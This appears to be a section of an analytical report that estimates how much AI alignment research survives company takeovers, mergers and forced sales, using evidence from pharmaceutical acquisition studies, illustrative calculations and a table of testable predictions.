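The studies of inventors allow a rough calculation of how much research survives. Imagine an alignment team of 100 researchers who are all equally productive. After a takeover, 12 more of them stop doing research than would have stopped anyway, and 15 more move to other organisations, where they produce 30% less. The other 73 stay and produce 11% less. The company then keeps

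73 × 0.89 = 65%

of the output it would have had. The field as a whole also keeps the work of those who moved, 15 × 0.70 = 10.5, which brings its total to about 75%.

Now suppose that outside jobs are plentiful, so that only 5 stop, 40 move and 55 stay. The company keeps only 49% of its research, but the field keeps 77% of it, slightly more than before.

The 12 and the 15 are near the middle of the ranges that Ornaghi and Cassi estimated for drug companies. The 5 and the 40 are guesses about a job market in which several rich companies compete for the same people. The calculation assumes that the company doesn't replace anyone who leaves.

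The losses of 30% and 11% are too low for the first five years. Measured against output after the deal alone, they were 59% and 23%, and by the fourth and fifth years about 25% and 4%. The choice affects the answer:

| Output lost by those who move and those who stay | Few outside jobs: company keeps | Few outside jobs: field keeps | Many outside jobs: company keeps | Many outside jobs: field keeps |
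|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 11% | 65% | 75% | 49% | 77% |
| 59% and 23% (first five years) | 56% | 62% | 42% | 59% |
| 25% and 4% (fourth and fifth years) | 70% | 81% | 53% | 83% |

In the middle row, plentiful jobs make things slightly worse for the field, because researchers who move produce so much less at first. So we can say that easy movement between AI companies makes the company's loss larger, but not that it protects the field.

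It is also generous to assume that everyone was equally productive, since exits rose most among the most productive inventors. If the 12 who stopped had each produced twice as much as their colleagues, the company would keep 58% instead of 65%, and the field would keep 67% instead of 75%.

Patents are also a poor measure of alignment research, because they don't show whether someone still works on the same problem. A researcher whom the buyer moved from alignment to a product team could appear to have stayed and recovered. Someone still doing alignment research would appear to have stopped if the new owner kept their results secret for five years.

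### What if the sale is forced?

Most of the deals in these studies were not emergency sales. The companies in Ornaghi and Cassi's sample sold for about €2.7 billion on average. An AI company that can't pay for its computing power might have to accept any buyer within weeks or close.

No study seems to have measured what happens to research after a forced sale. Ornaghi and Cassi repeated their analysis with financial data on the companies, in case buyers choose companies in a particular financial condition. The results hardly changed, so weak finances probably don't explain the losses after ordinary deals. But we can infer little from this about a company with a month's cash left. Slightly more encouragingly, Danzon and colleagues found that the small drug companies with the strongest reasons to merge did relatively well afterwards.

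A damaging sale can still be better than closure. Suppose that when the company closes, 25 of its 100 researchers leave the field and the other 75 move elsewhere and produce 30% less. The field then keeps about 53% of the team's output, compared with 75% after a sale in the first version of the illustration. If the company would otherwise have survived unharmed, the field loses 25% of that output through the sale. With these invented numbers, the sale is better for the field only if the chance of closure without it is above about 52%.

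A crisis that affects the whole industry would be worse than one company's failure. Competitors would not be hiring, so fewer people would move, and more would give up or stay because they had nowhere else to go. The buyer would probably be short of money too. In a forced sale, cost cutting is therefore likely to be the main risk, ahead of losing staff, though confidence in this is low.

### Checking the predictions

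Outsiders could check most of these predictions from papers, staff profiles and the companies' own safety reports:

| Prediction | Confidence | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier companies merge: fewer separate approaches within three years | Moderate | Teams on the same problem combine, and one method disappears | Both teams keep their own leaders and methods |
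| Two frontier companies merge: alignment effort 5–20% lower | Low | Alignment staff grow more slowly than at unmerged AI developers | They grow as fast or faster |
| A technology company buys a developer: 5–19 extra departures per 100 within two years | Moderate | More people leave than at similar developers in the same months | No difference, or fewer departures with steady output |
| A technology company buys a developer: up to a third fewer papers on future systems within three years | Low | These papers decline while tests of current models continue | Both kinds of work grow or shrink together |
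| A company buys a small safety lab: a third of staff gone in a year, over half in three | Moderate | Departures well above those of the buyer's ordinary hires | Most of the original staff still there after three years |
| A company buys a small safety lab: work turns to the buyer's products | Moderate | The lab stops testing other companies' models | It still publishes and serves outside clients two years later |
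| Any of these deals: the buyer rarely means to stop the work | Moderate | Projects end no more often where they had delayed the buyer's products | Internal documents show a plan to end them |
| A forced sale: budget cuts do more damage than departures | Low | The buyer closes projects whose staff wanted to stay | The budget survives but the staff leave |

A count of departures has to begin well before the deal, since some people, like four of xAI's co-founders, leave before it happens.

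Some warning signs are visible before a deal closes. *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) suggests that competition authorities look more closely at companies where a few people produce most of the inventions or where research teams depend heavily on each other. Many alignment teams would probably meet both conditions. The paper also suggests asking whether promises to keep staff are credible and whether the buyer plans to close or move laboratories.

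A merger between two AI developers, Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, may soon provide a partial test. They signed an agreement to combine in September 2026, subject to regulatory approval. Cohere says the new company will have more than 1,000 employees and will keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Neither company is at the frontier, so we would learn more about duplicate research in general than about alignment. Since an office can stay open while its research changes, recording what the Heidelberg researchers are working on now and checking again in three years would be more useful than only tracking whether the office stays open.
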